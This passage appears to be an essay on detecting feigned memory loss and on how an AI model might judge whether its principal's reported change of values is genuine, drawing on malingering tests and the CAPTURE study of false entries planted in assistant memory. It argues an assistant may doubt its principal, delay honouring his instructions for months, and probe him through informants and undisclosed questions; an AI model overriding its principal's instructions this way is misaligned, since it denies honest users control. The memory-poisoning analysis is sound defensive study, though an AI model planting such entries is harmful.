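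The Test of Memory Malingering shows people 50 drawings and then asks them to pick each one out from a pair. Most patients with real memory disorders do well because the test is so easy, so a low score can suggest feigning. Martin, Schroeder and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Test of Memory Malingering*. At the usual cut-offs, the test correctly cleared 96 to 98 per cent of people who weren't feigning but detected only 46 to 56 per cent of those who were.

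*Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* stresses that the meaning of a failed test depends on how common feigning is. Suppose the test flags half of the people who are feigning and 3 per cent of those who aren't. If 100 people in 1,000 are feigning, it flags 50 of them and 27 honest people, so about a third of those flagged are honest. If 400 are feigning, only about 8 per cent of those flagged are honest.

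Martin and colleagues also found that the test misclassifies far too many people with dementia as faking. An old man who really is losing his memories would therefore be at particular risk of an assistant accusing him of lying.

The test also doesn't work on someone who claims to have forgotten only one event. Jelicic describes another method, in which the examiner asks about details of that event and offers two equally plausible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right, so a score well below half suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. Randy, a man accused of stabbing his girlfriend to death, got 14 out of 20 wrong.

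Someone who was guessing would have less than a 6 per cent chance of getting at least 14 wrong. Jelicic mistakes this for the chance that Randy's amnesia was genuine, which also depends on the other evidence, such as his high score on a questionnaire about improbable symptoms.

An assistant could ask the landowner about the evening he signed the document, using details from his brother-in-law's letter. But this works only if he couldn't have learned them elsewhere, and he has been hearing and telling the story for 25 years. A score of about half would also prove little, because a man who has forgotten could get it, and so could one who is pretending more carefully.

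### A limit on telling true updates from false ones

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an outsider plants false information in an assistant's memory of its user. When a new statement contradicts that memory, the assistant must decide whether the user has really changed his mind.

They first consider rules that use only recency and source. Recency is how long ago anything last confirmed the belief that the statement contradicts. Source is where the statement came from, such as the user's own messages or a shared document. Let $A$ be the share of genuine updates that a rule accepts and $B$ the share of false ones it accepts. The two error rates, $1-A$ and $B$, add up to $1-(A-B)$.

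The difference $A-B$ can't be larger than $\delta$, which measures how well recency and source distinguish genuine from false updates. It is 0 if both kinds show the same pattern of timing and source, and 1 if their patterns never overlap. So

$$(1-A)+B\ge 1-\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3, for example, a rule that accepts 80 per cent of genuine updates must also accept at least 50 per cent of false ones. An outsider can reduce $\delta$ by imitating genuine updates, and the worst case is the smallest $\delta$ they can achieve this way. The limit applies to rules that use only these two facts, so a rule that also uses the rest of the user's history may do better.

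The theorem concerns outsiders, who Hossain and colleagues assume can't impersonate the user or tamper with his answers. Extending it to a principal who lies about himself is an inference. He owns the trusted source, so his lies and his honest statements come through the same channel, and he can choose when to speak. If he times his lies as he would time an honest announcement, $\delta$ will be close to 0. A rule that accepted 80 per cent of his reports of real changes would then have to accept about 80 per cent of his false reports.

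On the researchers' simulated test cases, a filter based only on source let through 20.0 per cent of false entries and followed 74.1 per cent of genuine updates. Their system, which uses the history and sometimes asks the user, let through 11.5 per cent and followed 83.5 per cent. But against outsiders who adapted to it, the system let through 24.7 per cent of false entries, no better than the filter's 22.1 per cent. None of these tests involved a user who was lying, so an assistant can't expect the same rates with the landowner.

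### Defences and their costs

Old records are the best protection against the landowner lying at fifty, because he can't change what his brother-in-law wrote 25 years earlier. They protect less well against deception by his younger self, who may have written his own letters with the future in mind.

Keeping them also reduces privacy. Hossain and colleagues let users see, revise and delete everything their system has recorded, partly because such a system can turn a sparse history into a fixed identity. This is a good safeguard for honest users, but it also lets a dishonest user choose which records to keep. Hossain and colleagues also stop the system from storing conclusions about protected attributes. If those included political beliefs, an assistant couldn't record the landowner's socialism, which the young man called essential.

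A compromise is to allow deletion but keep a count of the values that lose their evidence. Suppose the early letters documented 50 values, and the landowner has deleted the only evidence of ten. He still holds 24 of the remaining 40, or 0.60. He may still hold none, some or all of the other ten, so the assistant should report a range of 0.48 (24/50) to 0.68 (34/50). Deleting evidence would then make the estimate less precise instead of moving it in his favour.

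Informants can help, because the landowner doesn't control what his friends remember. But many of them have a stake in the result. His daughter may expect to inherit the land, and his old student friends want the peasants to have it. The assistant should ask them what he did or said, rather than whether he has changed, and give more weight to facts that people with opposite interests agree on. It should also get the landowner's permission first, since the whole family would learn from the questions alone that he is trying to take back the gift.

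The landowner's actions are better evidence if faking them would require a sacrifice. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam in a Brazilian social network, where a spammer could easily change some features of a message but couldn't remove a harmful link without defeating the message's purpose. Similarly, the landowner can easily recite old slogans, but he would lose a lot of income by lowering his rents for ten years. The sacrifice has to be large compared with what he stands to gain, however. If the estate is worth 100,000 roubles, he would still profit from giving the peasants 5,000 to influence the estimate. Requiring sacrifices also favours rich principals, because an equally sincere poor man may have nothing to give up.

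The assistant could hide its weights so that the landowner wouldn't know whether to work on his memories or his values. Hardt and colleagues say that secrecy isn't a robust solution, since rules leak and people can work them out from the results. In the rehearsal case, his memory score rose by 0.3 and his total by 0.09, so he could work out from that one result that the weight on memory is 0.3. The assistant could instead tell him part of the rule, but *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that choosing the best part to reveal can be NP-hard. Hiding the weights would also prevent him from challenging them or choosing his own. It seems better to publish the weights and keep secret which events the assistant will ask about.

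A warning may discourage some people from gaming the estimate. Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023) write in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* that warnings can reduce faking on personality tests by up to half but can also make applicants dislike the test. Unlike an applicant, who takes the test once, the landowner talks to his assistant every day, and a warning may lead him to stop confiding in it.

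Clarifying questions are useful when the assistant doesn't understand a statement. Hossain and colleagues show that if genuine and false updates are equally common, asking is better than any rule that never asks when

$$\kappa+\varepsilon<\frac{1-\delta}{2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost of asking and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the answer is wrong. If $\delta$ is 0.3, a question that costs 0.05 and gets a wrong answer one time in ten is worth asking, because 0.15 is less than 0.35. They admit that the result is nearly circular, since they define a genuine change partly by what the user confirms.

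The result also assumes that the answer is equally reliable for genuine and false updates. A lying principal breaks this assumption, because he will confirm both. The assistant therefore learns nothing by asking him "Have you really changed your mind?", but if it asks when he changed it and whom he told, it gets details it could try to check.

Finally, the assistant can lower the stakes of each estimate. The applicants in the admissions study described themselves less favourably when nothing depended on their answers, so the assistant should collect most of its evidence when no decision is pending. It should also avoid thresholds where possible. If the landowner could take back a share of the estate equal to his connectedness, the rehearsal would gain him 9 per cent of the land rather than all of it. But not every decision can be divided like this, and a patient person could influence many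 small estimates over the years.

### Disbelieving honest change

All these defences can lead an assistant to reject a real change. Suppose 20 of every 100 reported changes are false, and the assistant flags 80 per cent of the false reports and 10 per cent of the true ones. It will flag 16 false reports and eight true ones, so a third of the reports it doubts will be true.

Some of them may have good reason to want their old selves forgotten. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them. An assistant that doubted his recovery because it contradicted years of records would do the same. A more complete change would look more suspicious because it would resemble the records less.

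The assistant can limit the harm by asking for more evidence only when a mistake would be hard to undo. If the landowner asks it to stop reminding him of his ideals, it should stop, since it can start again the following week. If he asks it to cancel the gift so that he can sell the land, it has reason to wait and ask him again in a few months. But if he is being honest, he would spend those months under an instruction he no longer accepts.
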